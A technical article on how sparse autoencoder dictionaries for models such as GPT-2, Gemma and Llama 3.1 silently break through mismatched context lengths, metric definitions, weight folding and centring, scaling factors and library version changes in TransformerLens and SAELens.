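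Marks proposed further checks, including putting the true activations back in to see whether the loss returned to 3.3. He also asked Bloom to run the reverse test, evaluating Marks's dictionaries with Bloom's code. Bloom loaded one, got very bad results, and thought he had found the answer. His code subtracted the decoder bias b_dec from the activation before encoding, and he believed that Marks's did not. When he added the bias back to cancel the subtraction, the results became reasonable.

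This explanation was wrong. Marks pointed to the line in his code that did subtract the bias, and when Bloom tried the correction on all of Marks's residual stream dictionaries, it helped with only some of them. The explanation had looked convincing because Bloom had tested the correction on only one dictionary. No one in the thread explained why it worked there.

Logan Riggs found that the real cause was context length. When he loaded Bloom's dictionaries, his losses were close to Bloom's only within the first 128 tokens of a text. Bloom had trained and evaluated on contexts of exactly that length, while Marks had used contexts of any length. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

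So both sets of numbers were correct for the texts they were measured on, but the dictionaries failed on longer texts. Neither program raised an error. The failure was worst in early layers, which fits the much larger gap Marks had found in layer 1. Marks warned that for anyone who used the dictionaries on ordinary text, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly".

### Position embeddings

Marks ran the same test on one of his own dictionaries, for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, and found no such failure. He had trained it on sequences of up to 128 tokens, so short training contexts alone can't explain the failure. He guessed that the results differed because GPT-2 and Pythia encode position differently, or because his training sequences varied in length and were padded on the left, while Bloom's were all the same length.

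Another participant favored the first guess. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector at the start. A dictionary trained only on the first 128 positions gets no training on the other 896 vectors, so there is no reason to expect it to reconstruct them. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. They add nothing directly to the residual stream, so activations at positions 100 and 500 are much more alike than in GPT-2. The participant thought that either a different kind of embedding or longer training sequences would have prevented the problem.

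The explanation works best for layer 0, where the activation is just the token vector plus the position vector. It is less certain for later layers, where activations are roughly ten times as large, so the position vector is only a small part of the dictionary's input. Its effects on later computation could still matter.

Some further support comes from He and colleagues. They tested their dictionaries for Llama 3.1, which also uses rotary embeddings, on texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. This decline is mild compared with that of Bloom's dictionaries, which failed within eight times their training length. But the two projects differ in many other ways, and the cleanest test would be to train two GPT-2 dictionaries that differ only in context length.

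Short contexts were not unusual at the time. OpenAI used 64 tokens for all the experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, including those on GPT-2 Small. Users need to know the context length used in training. Neuronpedia's page for Bloom's layer 6 dictionary, *6-RES-JB*, now lists a context size of 128 along with the dataset. Marks suggested that publishers also report the increase in loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

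### Two codebases, two definitions

While Bloom and Marks were looking for the cause, they discovered that their programs used different formulas for metrics with the same name. Explained variance is usually 1 − FVU, but Bloom's code did not subtract the mean:

usual: 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Bloom's: 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

The second denominator is larger by ‖x̄‖², so the second score is always at least as high. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and ‖x̄‖² is three times the variance. The usual formula gives a score of 80%, and the second gives 95%.

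Marks had found 92% explained variance for layer 1 and 82% for layer 7, while Bloom reported 98% and 93%. Marks thought the gap arose because Bloom hadn't subtracted the mean. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake, but his figures hardly changed when he recalculated with the mean subtracted, so most of the gap probably also came from the long contexts. The formula could matter more in other models. Llama Scope also defines explained variance without subtracting the mean, so readers who compare its percentages with someone else's 1 − FVU will overrate it.

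The two mean squared errors differed even more. Marks's code used the plain squared error, while Bloom's, as Marks read it, divided it by the variance of the batch. Both then averaged over the entries of the activation, although the usual definition sums over them. This made Bloom's figures too small by a factor of 768 and Marks's by a factor of 512, the widths of their models. Another reader later noticed a square root in Bloom's formula, which would mean that the code divided by the length of the centered activation rather than its square, and that Marks's account of the difference was slightly wrong.

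OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* scales each activation to length 1, then divides the reconstruction error by the same baseline as fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The scaling stops a first token with a very large activation from dominating the score, but it also makes the score not comparable with an FVU computed on raw activations.

None of these differences would cause an error message. To check a published score, an outsider needs the formula or the evaluation code, not just the metric's name. Marks concluded that mean squared error is so hard to interpret that it may be better to report only explained variance.

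### BOS and context settings in SAELens

The SAELens component that collects activations takes the context length and whether to add BOS as explicit settings, `context_size` and `prepend_bos`. According to the changelog copied by Safety, an early change made adding BOS optional, and a later one added a warning for users who set a context length shorter than that of their pre-tokenized dataset and fixed a bug that allowed negative context lengths.

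The BOS setting still had problems in 2025. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists two fixes in one week of October:

- Version 6.13.1, from October 8, made `prepend_bos=True` work when the user has turned off the joining of documents into longer sequences.
- Version 6.14.1, from October 10, corrected the example notebooks, which looked for `prepend_bos` in the wrong part of the configuration. Version 6 had reorganized the configuration earlier that year.

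The second error probably stopped the program, since Python normally does this when code tries to read a field that doesn't exist. The first may well have given no warning. If the older code ignored the setting, as the wording of the fix suggests, a user who asked for BOS trained a dictionary on text without it, and the saved configuration still recorded `prepend_bos` as true. For Llama or Gemma, the activations would then be quite different from those the configuration implies. It is unclear whether any published dictionary has this problem. Anyone who trained one with unjoined documents before October 8, 2025 would have to check the actual tokens to find out.

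## Changes to model weights and code that alter activations

Two programs can load the same model, give it the same tokens and get the same predictions from different activations. Suppose one layer outputs 4 and the next multiplies its input by 3, for a result of 12. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's still gives 12, but the number in between is now 8. Interpretability libraries make changes like this, usually called weight processing, because some forms of a model are easier to analyze. A dictionary takes these intermediate activations as input, so it works properly only with the form of the model that its makers used.

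### Folding and centring

Most weight processing involves LayerNorm, a step that GPT-2 applies whenever attention or an MLP reads from the residual stream, and once more before it computes the logits. A set of notes for TransformerLens users, *further comments*, divides it into four steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ of the activation's entries from each entry.
2. Divide by the root mean square of the result. (A tiny constant, epsilon, prevents division by zero.)
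3. Multiply each entry by its own learned scale, w.
4. Add a learned bias, b.

For x = (3, 1, 2, 2), step 1 subtracts the mean, 2, to give (1, −1, 0, 0). Step 2 divides that by its root mean square, about 0.71, to give z = (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0).

Folding moves steps 3 and 4 into the next layer. That layer is linear, with a matrix W and a bias c, so

W(w ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(w)) z + (Wb + c)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal. The loader computes the two brackets on the right once and stores them in place of W and c. From then on the LayerNorm only has to output z. As an example, let w = (2, 1, 1, 1) and b = 0, and let one row of W be (1, 1, 0, 0). The original LayerNorm outputs (2.83, −1.41, 0, 0), from which the row reads 1.41. After folding, the LayerNorm outputs (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and the row is (2, 1, 0, 0), which again gives 1.41.

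Centring relies on step 1. The vectors (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 0, 0) differ by 2 in every entry, and step 1 removes that difference, so LayerNorm gives the same output for both. GPT-2 always applies LayerNorm before reading the residual stream, so the mean of the stream can't affect its predictions. The loader therefore adjusts the weights and biases of everything that writes to the stream (the token and position embeddings, attention and the MLPs) so that the entries of each output sum to zero. Every activation in the stream then has its own mean subtracted.

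The division in step 2 has to stay. Its divisor depends on the activation, so no fixed matrix can absorb it.

TransformerLens has also traditionally made two smaller changes. The first moves the value bias, a constant that each attention head adds to the vectors it collects from earlier tokens, into the bias of the whole attention layer. This is possible because the attention weights sum to 1, so the head's averaging step leaves the constant unchanged. The second subtracts a constant from all the logits at each position, which does not affect the predicted probabilities.

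| Rewrite | Activations that change | Activations that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | Output of each LayerNorm | Residual stream, MLP neurons, attention and MLP outputs |
| Centring writing weights | Embeddings, residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Output of each LayerNorm, MLP neurons |
| Folding value biases | Values and averages inside each attention head | Output of the attention layer, residual stream |
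| Centring the unembedding | Logits | Everything before the logits |

### The effect on a dictionary

Take a feature whose encoder row is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). It reads 3 from the raw activation (3, 1, 2, 2) and 0 from the centred one. For an encoder row e, the gap is always the mean of x times the sum of the row:

e · x − e · (x − μ1) = μ Σ eⱼ

Here 1 is a vector of ones, and the gap is 2 × 1.5 = 3. With an encoder bias of −1 and a ReLU, the feature's activation is 2 in one program and 0 in the other.

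The mean differs from token to token, so adjusting the encoder bias can't repair the mismatch. The size of the error also varies by feature. If a row has length 1 and its entries have random signs, their sum is typically around 1 in size at any model width, so the error for a typical feature is about as large as μ. A few huge entries can make μ large. In GPT-2, entries 447 and 138 of the residual stream have the largest typical size, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Since the vector has 768 entries, a single entry of 1,000 raises its mean by 1.3.

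A user with raw activations can use a dictionary trained on centred ones by subtracting each activation's mean before encoding. The reverse mismatch is harder to fix because centring discards the mean, so a user with centred activations generally has to reload the model to use a dictionary trained on raw ones.

Leaving out the mean subtraction could be quite harmful. When every training activation has a mean of zero, adding the same number to all entries of an encoder row doesn't change any feature strengths. The row sums are therefore arbitrary, set by the initial weights and the optimizer, and on raw activations they add a different error to each feature. The effect on L0 and FVU would be simple to measure for the well-known GPT-2 dictionaries, but nobody seems to have published it.

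### Why newer models escape centring

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which has no bias and skips step 1, subtracting the mean, so the mean affects the output. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2, 2) into (1.41, 0.47, 0.94, 0.94), but after the mean is subtracted, the same vector is (1, −1, 0, 0), which becomes (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). Centring the weights would therefore change the model's predictions, so a loader must not do it. The problem mainly affects older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

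Folding the scale still works with RMSNorm if the loader switches off the steps for biases and centring, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Gemma 2 is a partial exception because it has extra RMSNorms after attention and after the MLP. Their output goes straight into the residual stream, with no linear layer in between to absorb the scale. Gemma 2 also passes its logits through a nonlinear function that limits their size, so subtracting a constant from them beforehand would change the probabilities.

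Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope transcoders on the output of the RMSNorm before each MLP, after folding the norm's scale w into the MLP weights. The transcoders therefore expect the normalized vector z, whereas the original model computes w ⊙ z at that point. Both vectors have 2,304 entries, so giving a transcoder the original model's MLP input raises no error, even though each entry has been multiplied by the corresponding entry of w.

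Lieberum and colleagues published the loading code for this reason, with comments on which settings are valid for Gemma 2. At least one later project followed it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports loading the model with folding applied. Users can also check the length of each input vector. After RMSNorm without its scale, every activation has a length of √2,304 = 48, apart from rounding. If the lengths vary noticeably between tokens, the scale is probably still being applied.

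### The new defaults in TransformerLens 3.0

Before version 3.0, most TransformerLens users loaded models with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, which folded and centred the weights unless the user turned this off. Version 3.0, announced on April 17, 2026, introduced a loader called TransformerBridge that keeps the original weights. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

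The old loader still works in version 3 and still processes weights, so upgrading the library shouldn't change the results of an old notebook. Replacing the loading line can change them. For GPT-2, that edit alone switches the residual stream from centred to raw activations.

Code that uses the old hook names may or may not fail with an error that reveals the change. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the old names still work on the new loader, and its example needs no compatibility mode. But according to the table in *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the old names work only after the user turns that mode on. If the table is right, a notebook that uses the new loader and the old names with the mode off will stop with a missing-key error, but if the guide is right, it will run and return raw activations under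 the name that used to give centred ones.

Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, and the user has to reload the model to undo it. In a notebook, the same variable can therefore give centred or raw activations depending on which cells ran first. Setting `no_processing=True` adds the old hook names but leaves the weights unchanged.

The recommended setting depends on the task. TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for measuring how a direction in the residual stream affects the logits, and warns that the original weights give wrong attributions. Folding matters here because the final LayerNorm's scale can change the order of the tokens. Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 1), the scale is (3, 0.1), and two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The feature promotes the second token more when the scale is left out (1.5 against 1), but the first token more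 when it is included (3 against 0.15). A dashboard's list of promoted tokens can therefore depend on whether its makers folded the final LayerNorm, even when the dictionary and all the strengths are the same.

The documentation also advises against compatibility mode for anyone who wants logits that match Hugging Face's, because "folding changes weights". But the same page calls folding mathematically equivalent. The larger difference comes from centring the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. Comparing log probabilities instead removes this difference.

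### Which setting the GPT-2 dictionaries need

OpenAI's example code for its GPT-2 dictionaries loads the model with `center_writing_weights=False` and leaves folding on. These settings suit the five places the dictionaries cover: two points in the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and the MLP's neurons. Centring would change the activations at all of these except the neurons, but folding changes none of them.

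The setting probably affects OpenAI's strengths less than it would another dictionary's. OpenAI's paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes subtracting each activation's mean before encoding, which would cancel the difference. The setting could still affect the error score in the example code, which divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation. The squared length is 18 for (3, 1, 2, 2) and 2 for the centred version, so the same error would give a score nine times as large.

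A user who moves this example to the new loader should skip compatibility mode or enable it with `center_writing_weights=False`, because the standard migration recipe would turn on the centring that OpenAI turned off.

The setting for Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries is harder to find. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the number of tokens, but not how the model's weights were treated. The model card, Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, also omits this. The first place to look is the `cfg.json` configuration file that comes with each dictionary in the newer repository, jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*. Bloom most likely used centred activations, since that was the default in TransformerLens when he released the dictionaries in February 2024.

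The dictionaries' reconstructions can help show whether Bloom used raw activations. He initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average. If all the activations had a mean of zero, the initial bias did too, and training would have pushed the reconstructions toward a mean of zero. Reconstructions with means far from zero would suggest that he did use raw activations.

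Newer dictionaries are more likely to use raw activations. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says it is "often best" to turn off centring, without giving a reason. One advantage is that the finished dictionary also works with activations from Hugging Face's own code. The option is set through `model_from_pretrained_kwargs`, and SAELens refers users to a dictionary's `cfg.json` for its training settings. SAELens accepts any tensor of the right width when the dictionary runs, so the user has to check that the centring setting matches the one used in training.

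### One place, several names

The same place in a model has different names in different software. These all refer to the residual stream between blocks 5 and 6 of GPT-2, counting from 0:

| Software | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, old names | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` or `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` |
| TransformerLens, new names | `blocks.5.hook_out` or `blocks.6.hook_in` |
| Hugging Face | output of `transformer.h.5` |
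| OpenAI's dictionaries | `resid_post_mlp`, layer 5 |
| Bloom's dictionaries | layer 6 |

"The layer 6 residual stream dictionary for GPT-2" is ambiguous because Bloom's dictionary reads the stream as it enters block 6, while OpenAI's `resid_post_mlp` dictionary reads it as it leaves. To compare dictionaries for the same activation, a researcher has to pair Bloom's layer 6 with OpenAI's layer 5. In *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, dams2005 uses the label "post-layer residual stream", which at least makes clear which side of the block is meant.

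Some hook names also change their meaning between models. In compatibility mode, hooks such as `blocks.{i}.hook_attn_in` normally read the residual stream before the LayerNorm. Post-norm architectures, such as OLMo 2 and models similar to BERT, place the normalisation elsewhere in the block, so TransformerLens makes an exception and the same hooks read the stream after attention. A script that collects this hook from both kinds of model will mix activations from different stages without raising an error. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models are safer because they lack the separate hooks for query, key and value inputs, so code that requests them should fail.

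### Errors in reimplemented models

The rewrites described so far preserve the model's predictions, at least in exact arithmetic. The older TransformerLens reimplementations could also differ from the original model by mistake. Larson, the library's maintainer, described any divergence from Hugging Face's version as "a latent source of bugs". The project's issue tracker had a label for such reports, "implementation-inaccuracy", which Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists on a report that Llama 3.3 70B did not work.

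The release notes record several corrections:

- Version 2.2.0 added Gemma 2 and "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to a copy of the changelog from Safety CLI. The developers urged everyone to update.
- Version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for Llama 3.1, as TransformerLens' release notes report, and added a tool for comparing logits between models.
- Version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behavior in Hugging Face's code. The notes for that release also list a fix for strange outputs from the BLOOM language models and a new default that omits their BOS token.
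- Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary embeddings again, shortly after 2.15.0 had improved support for Llama 3.3 70B, according to the later release notes.

The rotary base sets how fast rotary embeddings rotate each pair of entries in the queries and keys. A wrong base is easy to miss on short prompts because the error in the angle grows with the distance between tokens. For pair i in a head of width d, the angle per token is base^(−2i/d). In a head of width 128, pair 32 rotates by 0.0014 radians per token with a base of 500,000 and by 0.01 with a base of 10,000. Over 100 tokens, these angles grow to 0.14 and 1.0 radians, so the attention weights and every activation that depends on them can be quite wrong.

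None of these notes gives the size of the errors. Bloom's dictionaries predate version 2.2.0, so they may describe GPT-2 activations slightly different from those that later versions produce, though the phrase "across the board" doesn't establish whether GPT-2 changed or by how much. A dictionary for Llama 3.1 would be a greater concern if its makers used long texts and a version before 2.8.1, but there is no known case.

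Differences in how code applies a scaling constant can also change activations. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the model's width. According to a comment in Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code, lower precision rounds √3,072 = 55.4256 to 55.5, which makes the embeddings about 0.13% larger. A programmer who reimplements the model from the formula would use the more accurate number and get slightly different activations. Gemma 2 2B doesn't have this problem because the square root of its width is exactly 48. Applying the factor twice would cause a much larger error. TransformerLens' documentation warns developers about this because the new Gemma adapters already use an embedding module that does the scaling.

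Epsilon, the constant that prevents division by zero in LayerNorm, caused a more serious mismatch. A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading into TransformerLens a version of GPT-2 whose LayerNorms have been disabled. A very large epsilon makes the divisor almost constant, which effectively turns off the normalisation. TransformerLens overwrites this with the usual small value, so the code sets epsilon again by hand. Otherwise, the user would be studying a model with working LayerNorms.

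Even a correct rewrite of a model's weights can introduce rounding differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts, these differences can change which experts are used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of Mixtral, one such model, differed from the original's with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision.

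### Changes in the original code

The new TransformerLens loader runs Hugging Face's code directly, which removes most of the risk of reimplementation errors, but that code also changes. Dumas (2025) describes one such change in *nnterp*. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple whose first item was the activation tensor. From that version on, they returned the tensor itself, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

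The likely cause is the common expression `output[0]`, which researchers use to get the activations out of the tuple. If `output` is already a tensor, it selects the first text in the batch instead. The result still has an entry for each token and the correct width, so a dictionary can encode it. An experiment that adds a vector to the activations might change only the first text, and the average effect would look much weaker than it is.

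Dumas's library, nnterp, also runs Hugging Face's code but gives the layers of different models the same names. It caught the change on the first day because it tests each model when it loads. The tests check the shapes of the outputs, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether interventions affect the result, and whether skipping layers preserves the order of cause and effect. A model with centred weights could pass all four tests, since none of them compares its activations with those that a dictionary's makers used.

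## Scaling, biases and file conversion when a dictionary is loaded

A dictionary can receive exactly the right activation and still give wrong strengths, because the encoder formula σ(W_enc x + b_enc) leaves out several choices that differ between projects:

- Input scaling. Some dictionaries need activations multiplied by a fixed factor, some rescale each token's activation separately, and some take raw activations.
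- Decoder bias. Some encoders subtract b_dec from the activation first.
- Activation function. The loader needs the right σ, with its K or its thresholds.
- Decoder length. Some encoders consider the length of each decoder column when they choose the active features.

None of these choices affects the shapes of the arrays, so a loader that gets one wrong will usually run without an error.

### Scaling by a fixed factor

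Activations in one layer can be many times longer than in another, and squared error grows with the square of the length. Many projects therefore scale activations to a standard size, so that the same training settings work everywhere. The usual factor is

c = √d / (average norm of x)

where d is the width. An older version of SAELens estimates the average from 1,000 batches before training starts.

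Suppose a model has a width of 2,304 and its activations have an average norm of 120. Then c = 48/120 = 0.4. Take a feature with an encoder bias of −1.5, and call the product of its encoder row and the raw activation its projection. With a ReLU, the feature's strength depends on how often the software applies c:

| Scaling | Projection 5 | Projection 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied once (correct) | 0.5 | 0 |
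| Omitted | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Applied twice | 0 | 0 |

Without scaling, a weak response becomes seven times as strong, and a feature that should be silent becomes active. The feature should activate only when its projection is above 3.75, but now it activates above 1.5. If most features have negative biases, L0 will rise. When c is greater than 1, omitting the scaling has the opposite effect, and features that should be active fall silent.

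Omitting the scaling doesn't change the L0 of a TopK dictionary, but it can change which features are selected. Suppose a second feature has a projection of 3 and a bias of −0.5. Its pre-activation is 0.7 with scaling, above the first feature's 0.5, but 2.5 without scaling, below the first feature's 3.5.

The reconstruction is also wrong. The decoder was trained to output scaled activations, so the user has to divide its output by c. With correct scaling, the feature with a projection of 5 adds 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times its decoder direction to the reconstruction. If the user neither scales the input nor divides the output, that feature adds 3.5 times its decoder direction, and the feature that should be inactive adds 1.0 times its own.

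Descriptions of the factor can be misleading. The older SAELens documentation says that the fixed-factor option divides activations by their average norm, but the code multiplies them by c. The results differ by a factor of √d, or 48 in this example. Similarly, He and colleagues write that they normalize each input to a norm of √d, which suggests that every activation ends up with the same length, but their formula uses the average norm, so it gives one factor for all tokens.

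The code can also be wrong. The documentation for saev, an SAE library for vision models, mentions a bug in the library's scaling and advises users to turn scaling off.

### Folding the factor into the weights

Publishers can fold c into the weights so that users don't have to apply it themselves. The two common ways of doing this give the same reconstruction.

One way is to multiply W_enc by c and divide W_dec and b_dec by c. The encoder then computes (cW_enc)x + b_enc, which equals W_enc(cx) + b_enc, so the strengths don't change. The feature in the example still has a strength of 0.5.

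The other way is to leave both matrices unchanged and divide both biases by c. The encoder bias becomes −1.5/0.4 = −3.75, and the strength is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25. Every strength is now 2.5 times as large. This has the advantage that if the decoder column has length 1, the strength equals the length of the vector the feature adds to the raw activation. But a rule such as "count the feature as active above 1" gives different answers for the two files, although both files are correct.

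Dividing the biases by c is enough for ReLU and TopK dictionaries. A JumpReLU dictionary also needs its thresholds divided by c, because folding changes the values that the encoder compares with them. OpenMOSS's *Models*, the documentation of a library from the group behind Llama Scope, includes a folding function that divides the biases but not the thresholds. Unless other code adjusts the thresholds, folding a JumpReLU dictionary this way changes which features are active.

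SAELens may have had a different problem, because its older folding function appears to multiply only one array by c. If that array was W_enc and the decoder stayed the same, the strengths were right but the reconstructions were c times the correct size. For c = 0.4, even a perfect dictionary would then have an FVU of 0.36 on activations with a mean of zero. SAELens added a test of folding for all its architectures in version 6.13.0, in October 2025.

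### Scaling each token separately

Other dictionaries rescale each activation by its own norm, so that every activation has norm √d, where d is its width. This discards the original norms. Suppose two activations of width 2,304 point in the same direction and have norms of 60 and 180. Multiplying both by a fixed factor of 0.4 gives norms of 24 and 72, so a feature can be stronger on the larger one. Rescaling each by its own norm gives both a norm of 48, so every feature has the same strength on both.

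LayerNorm scaling also subtracts the mean first. As with the model's own LayerNorm, a publisher can't fold either method's division into the weights, so the software has to apply the scaling every time and reverse it after decoding.

In the older SAELens code, `encode` stores each token's scaling factor for the next call to `decode`, which uses and then deletes it. Calling `decode` twice in a row therefore raises an error. But if a user encodes text A, then text B of the same length, and then decodes A's feature strengths, the code applies B's scaling factors to them without raising an error.

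dams2005 published both raw and LayerNorm dictionaries for OLMo 3 7B. The two for layer 15 have the same width and the same K, so only the configuration and the folder name show which input each one needs. dams2005 checked the exported arrays against an original training checkpoint and found a maximum difference of 0.0. A further test on 256 real activations produced finite reconstructions. These checks show that the export didn't damage the arrays, but a dictionary with the wrong scaling setting would pass both.

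LayerNorm scaling also got in the way of a study of model stitching, which learns a linear map plus a constant from one model's activations to another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move whole dictionaries from small models to larger ones. If the map takes an activation h of the larger model to Ph + q, the small model's encoder computes

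W_enc(Ph + q) + b_enc = (W_enc P)h + (W_enc q + b_enc)

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary encoder for the larger model. Chen and colleagues used the result as the starting point for training a new dictionary, which saved up to half of the computation.

OpenAI had already published TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, but these apply LayerNorm scaling to their input. The scaling puts a division between the map and the encoder, so the two can't be combined into one matrix. Chen and colleagues wrote that their method "does not extend as easily" to these dictionaries, and trained their own for GPT-2. A user could still run the map, the scaling and OpenAI's encoder in sequence, but that wouldn't give a set of weights to continue training from. Chen and colleagues noticed the mismatch in time, so it led to extra computation but not a wrong result.

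### The decoder bias

Many encoders subtract the decoder bias before they multiply by W_enc. This gives

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

so the subtraction only changes the encoder bias. If a loader leaves it out, each feature is off by a constant, the product of its encoder row and b_dec. When that product is 2, a feature that should have a strength of 0.5 reads 2.5 instead. The constant is the same for every token, so a converter can repair the mismatch exactly by replacing b_enc with the bracket on the right.

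The error can be large when b_dec is close to the average activation. Bloom mistakenly blamed this convention when he and Marks got different results.

In SAELens the setting is called `apply_b_dec_to_input`. The older version turned it on by default, although its documentation described it as "Not currently advised". Users therefore can't infer the setting from the library's advice and have to check the dictionary's configuration. dams2005's card doesn't list it, but several of the original checkpoints have "prebias" in their folder names, which suggests that those dictionaries subtract the bias first.

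### Thresholds and decoder length

Some publishers replace the activation function after training. With BatchTopK, a token's feature activations depend on the other texts in the batch, so SAELens saves these dictionaries with JumpReLU instead, which gives the same result for any batch size. He et al. also converted ordinary TopK dictionaries to JumpReLU, choosing a threshold that leaves K features active on average. A user who expects exactly K active features per token will get a different number on most tokens, even though the file is working correctly.

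The definition of JumpReLU can also cause errors. He et al. follow the usual rule, which leaves values above the threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The OpenMOSS documentation instead gives the formula as max(0, x − θ), which subtracts θ from every active feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 1.2 stays 1.2 under the usual rule but becomes 0.7 under the documented formula. Code written from the documentation would therefore make every active feature too weak.

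The length of a feature's decoder column matters because the feature's effect on the reconstruction is its value times that length. Doubling the length and halving the value leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one feature has a value of 3 and a column of length 0.5, for an effect of 1.5, and another has a value of 2 and a column of length 1, for an effect of 2. With K = 1, an encoder that ranks features by value picks the first, while one that ranks them by effect picks the second.

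By default, OpenMOSS's encoder compares features by their effect on the output. It multiplies each feature's pre-activation by the length of its decoder column, applies the activation function σ, then divides by that length. A loader that skips this scaling can choose the wrong features unless every column has length 1. A publisher can avoid this by rescaling each column to length 1 and multiplying the matching encoder row and bias by the old length.

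The weights alone don't show whether the publisher rescaled them after training. Hugging Face user sjgerstner asked Google whether it had normalized the decoder weights of the Gemma Scope transcoders, and Google replied that it had kept every decoder vector at length 1 during training. The answer matters to anyone who wants to repeat the training, but makes no difference to someone who only runs the transcoders.

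### Llama Scope in two libraries

Llama Scope, the set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, combines several of these conventions. He et al. trained TopK dictionaries on activations scaled by a fixed factor, taking decoder length into account. They report that after training they folded the factor into the biases, rescaled the decoder columns to length 1 and switched to JumpReLU. According to their paper, the finished dictionaries accept the model's original activations.

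At least one released file does not seem to match this description. The configuration of a dictionary for the residual stream after layer 7 still specifies a fixed factor, based on an average norm of about 5.9. The model has a width of 4,096, so c = √4,096/5.9, or about 10.8. If the dictionary does require scaled input, a user who follows the paper and supplies raw activations will be passing the encoder vectors that are about 11 times too short, and many features will probably not activate.

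The OpenMOSS library does not fold the scaling factor on loading unless the user sets `fold_activation_scale=True`. Its `encode` function doesn't scale activations either, so the user has to call `normalize_activations` first. Folding could also cause problems because the thresholds have to be rescaled with the biases. If the layer 7 dictionary's biases are divided by 10.8, its threshold would have to fall from about 0.17 to about 0.016.

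A program that converts such a file to another format has to translate the settings as well as the arrays. The names in the two libraries have little in common:

| Treatment of the activation | SAELens | OpenMOSS |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | `none` | `inference` |
| One fixed factor | `expected_average_only_in` | `dataset-wise` |
| Each token scaled to length √d | `constant_norm_rescale` | `token-wise` |
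| One factor for each batch | — | `batch-wise` |
| LayerNorm | `layer_norm` | — |

SAELens uses a separate conversion function for each foreign format and invites users to write their own for other libraries. According to a copy of its changelog, SAELens at one point had the wrong width for the larger Llama Scope dictionaries (131,072 features). A wrong width is fairly easy to find because it conflicts with the array shapes, but a wrong scaling mode doesn't conflict with anything in the file.

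OpenMOSS can also import dictionaries from SAELens. The standard OpenMOSS encoder does not subtract b_dec, so the importer has to move the subtraction into the encoder bias. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two libraries' outputs for the same Llama Scope file, which would be the simplest way to check both conversions.

### Checkpoints without a scaling factor

In older versions of SAELens, the component that supplied activations during training multiplied them by c, but the dictionary's `encode` function did not. Anyone who loaded the dictionary and gave it raw activations therefore omitted the scaling, even if the configuration listed the right mode.

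Two changes dealt with this, according to copies of the changelog. Around version 3.12, according to Safety CLI, the training program began to fold the factor into the weights when training ended. The same change let the library load precomputed factors from its list of published dictionaries and fold those in too. Checkpoints saved partway through training still lacked the factor until a later change added it. That later change also made the program delete the saved factor after folding, which helps prevent users from applying it twice.

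If an older checkpoint lacks its scaling factor c, the user has to estimate c again from the model's activations. The estimate depends on which tokens they include. Suppose a sequence has 127 tokens with a norm of 10 and a BOS token with a norm of 1,000. The average norm is 10 without BOS and 17.7 with it, so including BOS makes c 44% smaller. The text and model should also match those used in training because chat models, for example, tend to have larger activations than their pretrained versions. It is unclear whether any published result used an unscaled checkpoint.

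### SAELens version 6

SAELens 6.0.0 came out on July 14, 2025. It gave each type of dictionary its own class, moved some settings, such as `prepend_bos`, to `cfg.metadata`, and removed many old training options. The migration guide from SAELens warns that users will have to update their code, but the changes differ a lot in how much harm they can do:

| Change in version 6 | What happens to old code |
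|---|---|
| `SAE.from_pretrained` returns only the dictionary, where it used to return three values | Still works, with a warning |
| `SAETrainingRunner` has a new name | Old name still works |
| Settings moved to `cfg.metadata` or other parts of the configuration | Probably stops with an error |
| Options removed, including ghost gradients and `expansion_factor` | Probably stops with an error |
| JumpReLU thresholds start at 0.01 (before: 0.001), with a bandwidth of 0.05 (before: 0.001) | No error, but training gives a different dictionary |
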